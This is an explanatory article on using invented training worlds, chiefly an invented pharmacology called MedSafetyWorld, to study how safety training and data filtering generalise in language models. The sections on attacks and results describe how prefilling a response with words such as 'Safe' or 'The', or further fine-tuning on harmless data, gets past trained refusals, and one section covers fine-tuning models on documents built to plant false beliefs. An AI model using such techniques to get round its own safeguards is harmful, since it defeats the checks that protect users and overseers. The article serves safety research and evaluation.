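# Synthetic worlds for testing how safety training generalises in language models, and how to define safety within them

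## Why researchers test safety in invented worlds

A synthetic world is a set of entities, relations and rules, written by an experimenter, from which a program generates all or nearly all of a language model's training text. It might consist of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a degree and an employer. The experimenter knows every fact in this world and which facts follow from others, and can add a rule that labels some requests or answers unsafe. After training a model on the generated text, the experimenter can find out which unsafe answers the model gives, whether any training sentence contained them, and how far training the model to refuse some requests makes it refuse others. Researchers can rarely answer these questions with certainty for a model trained on web text, because of how developers train models and measure safety.

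### Training, refusal and attack

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. The text usually comes from a natural corpus, which consists of web pages and other text that people wrote for their own purposes. Nobody has specified everything that such a corpus contains or implies.

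A pretrained model continues harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, much as it continues harmless text. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a later stage in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses they want, including some refusals. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data* that most safety training happens in these later stages and can remain shallow, changing what a model does without much changing what it is able to do, so a model may refuse a harmful request that it is still able to answer.

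A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's refusal. Li and colleagues rank the usual tests by how hard they are to withstand. Models with ordinary safety training reliably refuse a harmful request stated outright. They do worse when an attacker manipulates the wording of the prompt, and generally worse again when the attacker can write the opening words of the response, so the model only has to continue from an apparent agreement. Attacks that fine-tune the model further are the hardest to withstand, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

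The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two ASRs are comparable only if they are based on the same harmful prompts, the same attacker resources, the same rule for counting attempts (one attempt or the best of many), and the same judge of what counts as success. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a few lines of code that search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A phrase search would count a rambling response that neither refuses nor helps as a successful attack, but a stricter judge would not. Without these details, readers can infer very little about which model is safer from an ASR of 30% in one study and 40% in another.

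A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so researchers also need to measure overrefusal, which means refusing requests that the safety rule counts as safe. Without this measurement, they can mistake a useless model for a safe one.

No supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset can list every harmful request, so developers rely on generalisation, the extension of learned behaviour to cases absent from training. Safety generalisation is the generalisation of safe and unsafe behaviour, and it can make a model more or less safe. For example, a model that learned to refuse ten kinds of request may also refuse an eleventh, but one that learned only harmless facts may combine them into a harmful answer.

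### Unclear labels and unknown training text

Researchers measuring how safety training generalises need to know which cases are unsafe and which are new to the model, and both are hard to determine with natural corpora.

Raters disagree about which responses are safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labelled responses from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the samples, and earlier studies suggest that human raters disagree more. Some disagreement is error. In a second dataset, for which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations, some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Some disagreement comes from vague policy. For example, the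 instructions did not specify whether a reply is safe if the model changes the subject after a user makes an offensive remark. Raters also have different values, and rewording the instructions will not remove the disagreement this causes.

BeaverTails came without detailed guidelines, so a sharper policy would presumably reduce the disagreement. But disagreement of that size makes an experiment hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher trains a model to refuse unsafe requests, tests it on new ones, and finds that it answers 15% of those labelled unsafe. The researcher can't tell from that percentage whether the refusals failed to generalise or the model's behaviour follows a slightly different but defensible line between safe and unsafe.

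The other obstacle is that nobody knows everything a model has trained on. *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers that train small models on invented text, uses the question "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" as an example in Part 3.2 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). A model could give the same correct answer, "no", in two ways. It may have recalled the answer from training text that says Biden's birth year is even, or inferred it from two other statements, that Biden was born in 1942 and that 1942 is not odd.

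Deleting the sentence from the corpus and training again can't rule out recall, because the same fact could appear in other wordings, such as "Is Biden's birth year divisible by 2?" In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li note that a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace could likewise get past a filter if it were reworded, written in French or ungrammatical. One remaining version in a trillion tokens is enough to make recall possible, so controlling even nearly all of the text isn't sufficient.

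A researcher can have a program write all the training text, inventing 100,000 people and a biography for each. For half of them, the researcher adds questions and answers about whether they were born in an odd or an even month. For the other half, the text contains only the biographies. If the model answers correctly about the second half more often than guessing would allow, it must have inferred the answers, since no sentence contained them. Allen-Zhu and Li ran experiments of this design and found that models that could state everyone's birth month perfectly still could not reliably classify it as odd or even, even after fine-tuning on 25,000 examples, unless they first wrote the month out. This weakness would be hard to see with famous people and web text, because the model may have read the answer in training.

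If a model recalls a dangerous instruction from its training data, removing the instruction from that data should solve the problem. That isn't enough when the model can infer the instruction from harmless statements, because a filter would have to remove those statements too.

Models can make inferences of this kind. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". Every known city in the data was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, so the model could not rely on nearby cities. The fine-tuned models could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, though no single document gave the answer. They did this more often than a baseline but not every time, and the ability was least reliable in smaller models faced with complex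 structures. The hidden city stood in for a dangerous fact that someone has removed from the training data without removing the hints to it.

### Between an invented world and the web

The Paris experiment controlled only part of what its models had trained on. The researchers knew that the name "City 50337" was new because they had made it from random digits. They did not know everything GPT-3.5's earlier training text contained about Paris, and the experiment depended on that text containing a lot about the city. Studies vary widely in how much of the training text the experimenter controls.

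At one end, the model starts from random parameters and trains only on generated text, as in the biography experiments. Researchers know everything the model was trained on, but the setup bears little resemblance to a commercial system. The standard model for the template-written biographies had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Researchers also add invented data to models already pretrained on natural text. In a common form of this, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that take a false proposition for granted, and the target model trains on them as if they were more pretraining text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a standard set of 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and one of its false facts was that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they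 actually rejected. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models on one fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact. This approach gives researchers a capable model that already writes fluent English, but the invented fact has to coexist with whatever the pretraining text implied, possibly including the real result of the Kansas vote.

In the most natural experiments, researchers keep a real corpus and change one thing about it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web corpus, but inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the text of only one model in each pair. They chose at random which items to insert and how often, from never to 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted material, and the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus. This design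 let them show, for instance, that a model memorises the same inserted text less well when the corpus around it is larger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining text about how AI systems behave, which is more closely related to safety. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model cut its score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

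Designs like these give good evidence about what one change does in a realistic setting, but much less about how a model reached a particular answer, because the rest of the corpus is still web text. They are also expensive and not fully realistic. The largest *Hubble* models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Wei and colleagues present their work as a way to bring experimental control to models larger than those in purely synthetic studies, which seems right. Researchers can use mostly natural text to test whether a piece of text caused a behaviour, but to test whether the model inferred an answer, they mostly have to invent the world.

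### The Physics of Language Models programme

Experiments in fully synthetic worlds take much of their method from *Physics of Language Models*, a research programme that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li began in 2023. According to the abstract of a tutorial on the programme, its aims are to divide "intelligence" into dimensions such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, create synthetic pretraining data for each, and look for laws that hold for all language models rather than just one version of GPT or Llama.

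The first worlds contained no facts. In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li reason that one can explain how a model performs a task only if there is a known algorithm to compare its inner workings with, and that there is none for most of the impressive things models do. So they invented their own context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with sequences of other symbols until only a finished string remains. The hardest grammars produced strings several hundred tokens long from an alphabet of three. A person might need scratch paper and half an hour to check one such string against the rules, but a textbook algorithm can do it by combining solutions to shorter stretches.

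Models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned to complete these strings according to the grammar's rules most of the time. The hardest grammar allows more than 10^80 different strings, so the models could not have memorised them all. The models' internal activity also encoded the tree of rules behind each string, even though the training text never showed that tree. Allen-Zhu and Li could check this because they had written the rules themselves.

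The biographies followed in September 2023. A program gave each of the 100,000 people six attributes, including birth date, university and employer, and wrote one sentence for each attribute from a pool of about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on everyone's biography, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, and tested it on the other half. The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when each person had a single biography, always in the same order. Accuracy rose above 96% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, even though the facts were the same. This should concern anyone who builds a synthetic world, because the effect of a careless choice of wording could have been mistaken for a limit on what models can learn.

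A second result bears directly on safety. The biographies give a person's name first, then the attributes. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the attributes and asked for the name, accuracy was close to 0% unless the training text already presented the facts in that order.

Other parts of the *Physics of Language Models* series used biographies to measure how much knowledge a model can store (Part 3.3, 2024) and used made-up school maths problems to argue that models solve such problems by generalising (Part 2.1, 2024). *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) has since re-examined this line of work.

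By 2025 researchers were using the programme to compare model designs. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes a "synthetic playground" of five pretraining tasks: following a chain of links, tracing a web of dependencies, storing biographies, doing arithmetic from memorised tables, and handling invented grammars. The paper compares this playground to the frictionless planes of physics. At the scale most universities can afford, random variation can move a benchmark score by 2–4 percentage points, enough to hide a real difference between two designs. In the playground, such differences show up in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

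Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested the playground's predictions on 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on one or two trillion tokens of natural text, partly reworded by language models. The predictions largely held. A small component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, which the playground had favoured, improved Transformers (the standard design) in every setting tested. However, no model reliably beat guessing on a very simple question that required combining two stated facts. Far smaller models learn this skill in the playground, where the training data contains many examples of it. These results are encouraging evidence that claims about architecture transfer to natural text, but they are not direct evidence about safety. The failure on two-step questions is also a reason to be careful with any claim that depends on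 models combining facts.

### What a safety world has to specify

The biographies already have most of what a safety experiment needs. They contain facts and a reasoning structure, which is the known chain of relations that a model must reverse or combine to reach an answer it was never shown. For example, a name leads to an employer, and the employer determines the city of work. The researcher also decides which sentences to include in the training data and which questions to hold out for the test. The biographies lack a safety rule, which is an explicit rule that labels each request, response or sentence as safe or unsafe.

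Suppose a researcher adds a safety rule to an invented world of biographies. Questions about a named person are safe, and so are reverse questions about employers, such as which company has its offices in a given city. A request to identify a person from a birth date and a birthplace is unsafe. Any two programs that apply this rule will agree on every label, which removes the disagreement among raters. But if every biography starts with the name, the near-zero reverse accuracy in Part 3.2 suggests that the model will hardly ever identify anybody, so its ASR will be close to zero even before it learns to refuse. The ASR alone would not distinguish this inability from safety. The test therefore has to include the permitted reverse questions, to check whether the model can reverse a relation at all. Li and colleagues used a similar split between permitted and forbidden directions in MedSafetyWorld,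 an invented world of drugs and their outcomes.

A rule can be exact and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that defines undesirable output as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The rule against identifying people is better because it resembles a real privacy concern. But a real privacy policy would depend on who is asking and why, and a world made only of names, dates and employers can't represent either.

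## How a world of drugs and outcomes is built

MedSafetyWorld is an invented pharmacology in which every fact links a drug or pair of drugs to an outcome. Li and colleagues built it to test whether a model can learn unsafe behaviour from safe data. Other researchers had used invented worlds to study how the mix of pretraining data shapes a model's internal representation of unsafe concepts, and how reliably one can remove a harmful ability. Li and colleagues knew of no such world that combined reasoning with a stated safety rule.

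The world has two versions. In the single-hop version, drugs lead directly to outcomes, and in the two-hop version, they cause changes inside the body that then lead to outcomes.

### The graph

The single-hop world is a graph, which is a set of points with connections between them, called edges. Its points are 10,000 compounds, which stand for drugs or treatments, and 1,500 outcomes, which stand for symptoms and other effects. Each of the 20,000 single edges, written (a, c), records that compound a is enough on its own to produce outcome c. Each of the 6,000 pair edges, written (a₁, a₂, c), records that outcome c results from taking compounds a₁ and a₂ together.

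A program generates all this in a fixed order. It begins by marking a random fraction of the outcomes as unsafe. Li and colleagues list the other settings of the graph but not this fraction, so it is unclear how much of the training text concerns unsafe outcomes. The program then creates the single edges:

1. It connects each compound to one random outcome, which makes 10,000 edges.
2. It looks for outcomes that still have no edge and connects each of them to a random compound. After 10,000 random draws over 1,500 outcomes, only about two should still be without one.
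3. It adds random edges, never repeating one, until there are 20,000.

For the pair edges, the program draws 6,000 different pairs of compounds from the roughly 50 million possible and gives each a random outcome.

On average, then, a single compound has two possible outcomes, and about 13 single compounds and four pairs lead to each outcome. A compound picked at random has about one chance in 750 of leading to a given outcome by itself, so a model that often names a correct compound is not guessing. The model also cannot work out a pair's outcome from what each compound does alone, because the program draws the pair's outcome independently. The model therefore has to memorise every interaction, whereas pharmacologists can predict some real drug interactions from how each drug works.

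### Names without meaning

The program builds names for compounds from drug-like syllables, as in "carvoraidon" and "bennexaafen". It builds names for outcomes by combining a word for a state with a term for a symptom or bodily process, as in "recurring light sensitivity". A small set of parts yields thousands of names.

Real generic drug names also share parts, but those parts indicate the type of drug. For example, names ending in "-olol" belong to beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The World Health Organization keeps a guide to these stems for people proposing new names, and its *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026) supplements that guide. Someone who knows the stems can guess roughly what an unfamiliar drug does. In MedSafetyWorld, "glynervoxil" and "navlorioxil" share an ending, but the random graph gives them no more in common than any other two compounds.

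Outcome names may be less neutral. The program marks outcomes as unsafe at random, but most of the examples that Li and colleagues print have labels that fit the words. "Acute appetite loss" and "diminished mental clarity" are unsafe, and "enhanced decision accuracy" is safe. An exception is "increased glucose regulation", which sounds beneficial but is unsafe. If words such as "diminished" and "enhanced" usually match the labels, a model could learn part of the safety rule from vocabulary alone.

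### From edges to sentences

The program turns each edge into sentences using templates, which are passages with gaps for the names. One template imitates a drug profile report. Filled in, it includes a reference number, glynervoxil as the agent, acute appetite loss as the observed outcome, and a claim that three laboratories replicated the finding. Another imitates a research summary that attributes an outcome to a compound. Extra details, such as the reference number and the replication claim, carry no information about the graph.

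Each edge in the single-hop world can produce three types of text:

- Forward examples go from the compound or pair to the outcome. Every edge gets them.
- Reverse examples go from the outcome back to the compound or pair. In the corpus that Li and colleagues' appendix describes, only edges with safe outcomes get them.
- Co-occurrence examples mention the compound or pair and the outcome together in some other form.

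The program writes each of the 26,000 edges once in each of 1,400 forward templates. This produces 36.4 million base sentences, 28 million from single edges and 8.4 million from pair edges. The program then adds reverse examples equal to 0.3 times the number of base sentences, using a pool of 1,400 reverse templates. It also adds co-occurrence examples from a pool of 1,000 templates, at 0.4 times the base amount for single edges and 0.8 times for pair edges.

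If each ratio refers to base sentences of the same edge type, the program adds about 10.9 million reverse examples and 17.9 million co-occurrence examples, for a total of about 65 million. The corpus has 2.6 billion tokens, or 40 per example, about the length of the shorter printed samples. The model has 135 million parameters and is trained from random weights on a single pass through the corpus.

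In the biography experiments, models could hardly use facts they had read in only one wording, which is why a corpus might state a fact 1,400 times. Every forward template appears with every edge, which also keeps its wording from indicating whether the outcome is safe. Reverse templates, however, appear only with safe outcomes in this corpus, so when the model is asked a reverse question about an unsafe outcome, it has never seen a reverse example with one.

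### The safety rule

Li and colleagues had a simple situation in mind, in which some users want ordinary medical advice and others want to know how to hurt somebody. They sort text by its direction and by the label of its outcome, which gives four categories:

| Category | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-safe | Drug A leads to lower blood pressure | Benign |
| Forward-unsafe | Drug B leads to heart failure | Benign |
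| Reverse-safe | Lower blood pressure can come from drug A | Benign |
| Reverse-unsafe | Heart failure can come from drug B | Harmful |

Only reverse-unsafe text counts as harmful, because it starts from a dangerous result and supplies the means.

Surprisingly, Li and colleagues count the forward-unsafe entry as benign, for three reasons. Users need to be able to ask whether a drug is dangerous, and the model should warn them if it is. The model also needs this knowledge to check whether a compound is dangerous before recommending it. Anyone can already look up a drug's side effects with a search engine, so a model that states them adds little risk.

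An experiment on inference needs a harmful sentence that follows from a harmless one, and this rule provides one for every edge with an unsafe outcome. The rule is useful for this even if "drug B leads to heart failure" and "heart failure can come from drug B" state the same fact.

Co-occurrence examples don't fit the four categories well, because the categories depend on direction as well as outcome. The program can label these examples by outcome, like all the other text, but a sentence that only mentions a drug and a symptom together may have no direction.

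### Three drugs by hand

A small example world might have three compounds, tarvelone, bromidaxil and quenorafen, and three outcomes. Calmer sleep and clearer memory are safe, and sudden fainting is unsafe. Suppose the program has to make four single edges and one pair edge.

The program first assigns each compound a random outcome. Tarvelone gets calmer sleep, bromidaxil gets sudden fainting, and quenorafen also gets calmer sleep. No compound leads to clearer memory yet, so the program links that outcome to a random compound, say tarvelone. This makes four single edges. For the pair edge, the program randomly picks tarvelone and quenorafen and assigns sudden fainting to the pair.

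With one forward and one reverse template, the five edges yield ten sentences:

| Edge | Forward sentence | Reverse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| tarvelone → calmer sleep | Tarvelone leads to calmer sleep. (forward-safe, benign) | Calmer sleep can come from tarvelone. (reverse-safe, benign) |
| tarvelone → clearer memory | Tarvelone leads to clearer memory. (forward-safe, benign) | Clearer memory can come from tarvelone. (reverse-safe, benign) |
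| quenorafen → calmer sleep | Quenorafen leads to calmer sleep. (forward-safe, benign) | Calmer sleep can come from quenorafen. (reverse-safe, benign) |
| bromidaxil → sudden fainting | Bromidaxil leads to sudden fainting. (forward-unsafe, benign) | Sudden fainting can come from bromidaxil. (reverse-unsafe, **harmful**) |
| tarvelone + quenorafen → sudden fainting | Tarvelone with quenorafen leads to sudden fainting. (forward-unsafe, benign) | Sudden fainting can come from tarvelone with quenorafen. (reverse-unsafe, **harmful**) |

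A filter that applies the safety rule perfectly deletes the two harmful sentences and keeps the other eight. Someone then asks what to give a person to make them faint. No remaining sentence starts from fainting and names a drug, but the three safe edges appear in both directions, so a careful reader can infer that whenever "X leads to Y" is true, "Y can come from X" is also true. Applying this to "Bromidaxil leads to sudden fainting" restores one deleted sentence, and applying it to the pair edge restores the other. The reader can now answer "bromidaxil, or tarvelone together with quenorafen" after reading only benign text. The second answer is arguably more worrying, because neither of those drugs does any harm alone in this world.

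### Whether a model can make the same inference

People make this inference easily, but a language model may not. Training a model to predict the next token in the forward sentence teaches it to write "sudden fainting" after "bromidaxil", but doesn't train it to write "bromidaxil" after "sudden fainting".

Training a model on other facts in both directions may not teach it to reverse a fact it has seen in only one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this in a world that other researchers had designed. It has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its reverse, which allows 40,000 sentences. They trained models on 39,800 of them and held out the reverse versions of 200 facts. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored near 0% on the missing 200, despite having seen thousands of examples of reversal. Models that also had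 to fill in hidden words did far better, scoring up to 100% in this world, but not when the training never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for. Models seem to need practice at producing that entity from the rest of the fact.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a world of families, described in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They generated it much as Li and colleagues generated theirs, using templates to turn the edges of a graph into text. The text about the people in their test always gave family relations in one order, such as "A is the father of B", and models did much worse on questions in the opposite order. The text gave jobs in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), and the gap almost disappeared for questions about jobs.

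After reading only that A is the father of B, the models could still usually say who the son of A is, and the best configurations got over 95% of such questions right. These questions mention A first, as the training sentence did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle mainly with word order rather than with what "father" and "son" imply.

This evidence suggests that a model trained on the eight benign sentences would do badly when asked what causes fainting, even with 1,400 versions of each sentence. However, Li and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text often name the right compound under attack, which makes the co-occurrence examples important. The corpus description limits reverse examples to safe outcomes but does not limit co-occurrence examples in this way. By the ratios above, an average single edge has 560 co-occurrence examples and an average pair edge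 has 1,120.

Li and colleagues print no co-occurrence example, so readers can't tell whether the compound or the unsafe outcome comes first. If the outcome comes first in some examples, the model practises the order that a harmful question requires, and its answer is closer to recall than to inference. If the compound always comes first, the model has reversed the order it was trained on, which the models in the other two studies mostly could not do. Anyone with the templates could check this in minutes.

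### Adding a step inside the body

In the two-hop world, 8,500 mediators link the 10,000 compounds to the 1,500 outcomes. A mediator represents a change in the body, such as "peripheral heightened nitric oxide signaling". Each compound causes exactly one mediator, and it takes two mediators to cause an outcome. The basic unit is a chain (a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, c), in which compound a₁ leads to mediator b₁, compound a₂ leads to b₂, and b₁ and b₂ together lead to outcome c.

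After marking the unsafe outcomes, the program gives each mediator its own compound and assigns the remaining 1,500 compounds to random mediators. About 84% of mediators should therefore have only one compound that causes them. The program then draws 10,000 different pairs of mediators, gives every outcome at least one pair, and distributes the rest at random.

Finally, it lists every combination of compounds that could cause each pair of mediators. If two compounds cause b₁ and three cause b₂, that pair gives six chains. With these sizes, the world should contain roughly 13,800 chains.

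Some training examples cover a full chain, and others cover only part of one: a link from one compound to its mediator, from a pair of compounds to a pair of mediators, or from a pair of mediators to an outcome. The program uses 200 templates for links between one compound and one mediator, and 700 for links between mediators and outcomes and for full chains. The corpus has 2.5 billion tokens and contains no co-occurrence examples.

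Here, a model may be able to make the harmful inference without reversing any facts. According to the written description, the program produces equal numbers of forward and reverse examples for every piece of a chain, and drops reverse examples only for full chains that end in an unsafe outcome. If so, the text names the mediators behind sudden fainting and the compounds behind those mediators. A model can then get from fainting to the two drugs by joining facts it has read in the right order.

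However, Li and colleagues' table of settings lists the reverse examples for these pieces as "safe", which suggests that the program also leaves out the step from an unsafe outcome to its mediators. The model would then have to reverse that step before it could join the facts. Reversing a step and joining facts are different abilities, and a model could have only one of them.

In the two-hop world, the model can also write out its intermediate steps. In one fine-tuning example, a user asks what to expect from cartaliotan taken with navlorioxil, and the response names both mediators before the outcome, increased vascular elasticity. The models in the biography experiments needed to write out such steps to say whether a birth month was odd or even.

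### Teaching the model to refuse

After pretraining, Li and colleagues turn part of the graph into prompts and responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data has 20,000 single-hop samples based on single edges and 6,000 two-hop samples based on full chains. The program writes each sampled edge or chain as a forward question and, with probability one half, also as a reverse question.

The safety rule determines how the model should respond. If a user asks for the main outcome of vorprilidon, the model should say it is diminished mental clarity, even though that outcome is unsafe. If a user asks for a compound that causes enhanced sensory integration, the model should name bendrexexil. But if a user asks for two compounds that could cause intermittent chills, an unsafe outcome, the model should refuse: "I'm unable to provide guidance on causing dangerous physiological effects."

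The refusals name no compounds, so they can't teach the model the harmful answers. A model that refuses every reverse question will fail on the safe ones, and a model that refuses whenever an unsafe outcome comes up will fail on forward-unsafe questions, so the model has to consider both the direction and the outcome. Li and colleagues hold out 500 questions per class for testing, and their accuracy score covers all three benign categories, so overrefusal lowers it.

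The number of refusals the model sees is unclear, because the settings include an "unsafe data refuse ratio" of 0.1 without explaining it. The ratio might mean that refusals make up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, which would be a small share for a model that has to learn when to refuse from these examples alone.

Li and colleagues use another dataset, of 5,000 harmless samples, to test whether harmless further training weakens the refusals in the single-hop world. They left out the two-hop world because they found it too unstable. In the evaluation section they describe the dataset as safe data in the reverse direction, but in the section on data construction they describe it as forward questions about pairs of compounds whose edges do not appear in the SFT data.

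The difference affects how to interpret the test. Reverse questions with safe answers give the model practice at going from an outcome to a compound, as harmful requests do, so it would not be very surprising if the model then answered more of those requests. Forward questions give no such practice, so if they weakened the refusals as much, that would be stronger evidence that the refusals were already fragile.

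## Unsafe answers learned from safe data

Li and colleagues trained small language models on MedSafetyWorld text after deleting every sentence that was harmful under their safety rule. The models still named a correct compound in response to 30.60% of harmful requests under one attack and 43.20% under another. Li and colleagues conclude that models can easily generalise unsafe behaviour from safe data. Their results show that deleting the harmful sentences is not enough to prevent harmful answers. But the models may not have inferred those answers, because the remaining text may have contained them in another form.

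### Five versions of the training text

The experiment compares five treatments of the same invented world:

- Baseline keeps everything, including harmful sentences such as "Heart failure can come from drug B".
- Filtering deletes the harmful sentences, which start from an unsafe outcome and name a cause. It keeps forward sentences such as "Drug B leads to heart failure".
- Filtering-plus deletes those forward sentences too, so no remaining text mentions an unsafe outcome.
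- Rewriting rewords each harmful sentence with a template that describes the unsafe outcome as dangerous.
- Filtering with reflections uses the same sentences as filtering and adds short verdicts on whether the preceding text is safe.

For each treatment, Li and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model from random weights on about 2.5 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it to answer permitted questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models then refused direct harmful requests, so the comparison between treatments depends on two attacks.

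In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first word of the response and the model continues from there. Li and colleagues tried two openings, the word "The" and the word "Safe" in angle brackets, and reported the higher attack success rate (ASR). In the fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on harmless examples and then asks it the harmful questions.

A simple program checks each response for a correct answer. If a model agrees to help but names the wrong compound, the attack counts as a failure. The ASR therefore depends on both the model's willingness to help and its ability to answer correctly.

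| Treatment | ASR, prefilling | ASR, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 30.60% | 43.20% |
| Rewriting | 43.00% | 62.00% |
| Filtering-plus | near 0% | near 0% |
| Filtering with reflections | 7.60% | 2.20% |

Li and colleagues plot the baseline's ASRs but do not state them in their text.

Guessing does not explain the models' correct answers. Picking compounds at random would succeed about once in 750 questions, but the filtering model answered correctly about 153 times in 500 under the prefilling attack, roughly 230 times the chance rate. Always naming the best-connected compound would not help much, since even that compound should lead to fewer than 1% of outcomes.

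With 500 questions, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish most of these figures. However, Li and colleagues report one result per treatment and do not indicate how much a second training run would differ.

Rewriting did worse than filtering, but it also removes less. A rewritten sentence that calls heart failure dangerous but still links it to drug B gives the model the answer along with a warning. The high ASRs show that the warning does not stop the model from using the answer, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can infer an answer it was not given.

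Filtering-plus serves as a control. Its training data contains no text about unsafe outcomes, so the model can't learn what causes them. Its near-zero ASRs therefore suggest that the filtering model's answers came from the text about unsafe outcomes left in its training data, and not from a flaw in the test.

Li and colleagues consider filtering-plus too damaging, because accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. They attribute the drop to the model having too little training data left. However, the permitted questions include ones about what a dangerous compound does, and the filtering-plus model was never trained on the answers to those. If the three kinds of permitted question count equally and are equally hard, losing only those answers would lower the score to about 49%. The actual score was higher, so the model may have done no worse on the other two kinds. The missing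 answers are still a loss to a user who wants to know whether a drug is dangerous.

### Safety reflections

A safety reflection is a short verdict on the text just before it. To add reflections to ordinary documents, Li and colleagues divide each one into segments of up to about 100 words and label each segment with a small classifier model. They insert "Safe" between two markers after a safe segment, and "Unsafe", the type of problem, and a marker that ends the text after an unsafe one.

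The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the rest of the text, so it should write them as it generates and stop after an unsafe one. The fine-tuning responses follow the same pattern, except that each begins with a verdict on the user's request.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had already built safety into pretraining, starting with a classifier that filters web text. According to Li and colleagues, that method also adds safety tags to unsafe text, but at random positions, so a tag can come before the content it is meant to mark. A reflection, by contrast, always comes after the text it is about, so the model gets practice at judging what it has just written.

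In MedSafetyWorld, the model with reflections had much lower ASRs than the filtering model and answered 75.00% of permitted questions correctly. It isn't obvious how the reflections lowered the ASRs. The printed answers to single-hop questions are one sentence long, so a verdict that follows the answer comes too late to stop the model from naming the compound, and the protection must take effect earlier.

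Li and colleagues also do not say which verdicts they attached to the invented sentences. Under the safety rule, everything left after filtering is benign, so every verdict would be "Safe" and the model would never practise writing "Unsafe" during pretraining. If the verdicts instead matched each outcome's label, the model would see thousands of examples of which outcomes are unsafe. This would help it refuse, but because of the extra labels rather than a habit of checking itself. The extra labels may not matter much, since the other models also learned to refuse direct requests.

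An additional comparison looks at what pretraining contributes. One model saw reflections only in fine-tuning, and the other saw them in pretraining as well. The figures are prefilling ASRs:

| Reflections in | Single-hop, "Safe" | Single-hop, "The" | Two-hop, "Safe" | Two-hop, "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.20% | 25.60% | 64.20% | 2.20% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 7.60% | 3.60% | 16.80% | 0.40% |

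Reflections in pretraining lowered the ASR in all four cases. The opening word of the response mattered about as much. In the two-hop world, the model with reflections only in fine-tuning had an ASR of 2.20% when the response began with "The" and 64.20% when it began with "Safe", so testing only "The" would have made the model look safe.

"Safe" is probably the stronger opening because it supplies the verdict on the request that the model would otherwise write itself. "The" may also be unusually weak in the two-hop world. A printed two-hop answer to a forward question begins "The paired use of" and then names two compounds. If the model continues in the same way after a harmful question, it has to name the compounds before writing out the steps that lead to them.

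The forged verdict tests reflections more harshly than filtering, because a model that never trained on verdicts would not have learned to treat "Safe" as permission. But two one-word openings are an easy test, since an attacker could supply half a sentence, such as "A compound that causes this is".

### The reversal curse

The simplest explanation for the filtering result is that the model was trained on "Drug B leads to heart failure" and reversed it. This would be surprising, because language models are known to be bad at reversing facts from their training data.

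Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact always put either the name or the description first. When questions followed the order of the training text, the largest model answered 50.0% correctly for name-first facts and 96.7% for description-first facts. When questions reversed the order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

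The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, to teach the models that such facts are reversible. This did not help, and neither did rewording each fact 30 times or using a larger dataset. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

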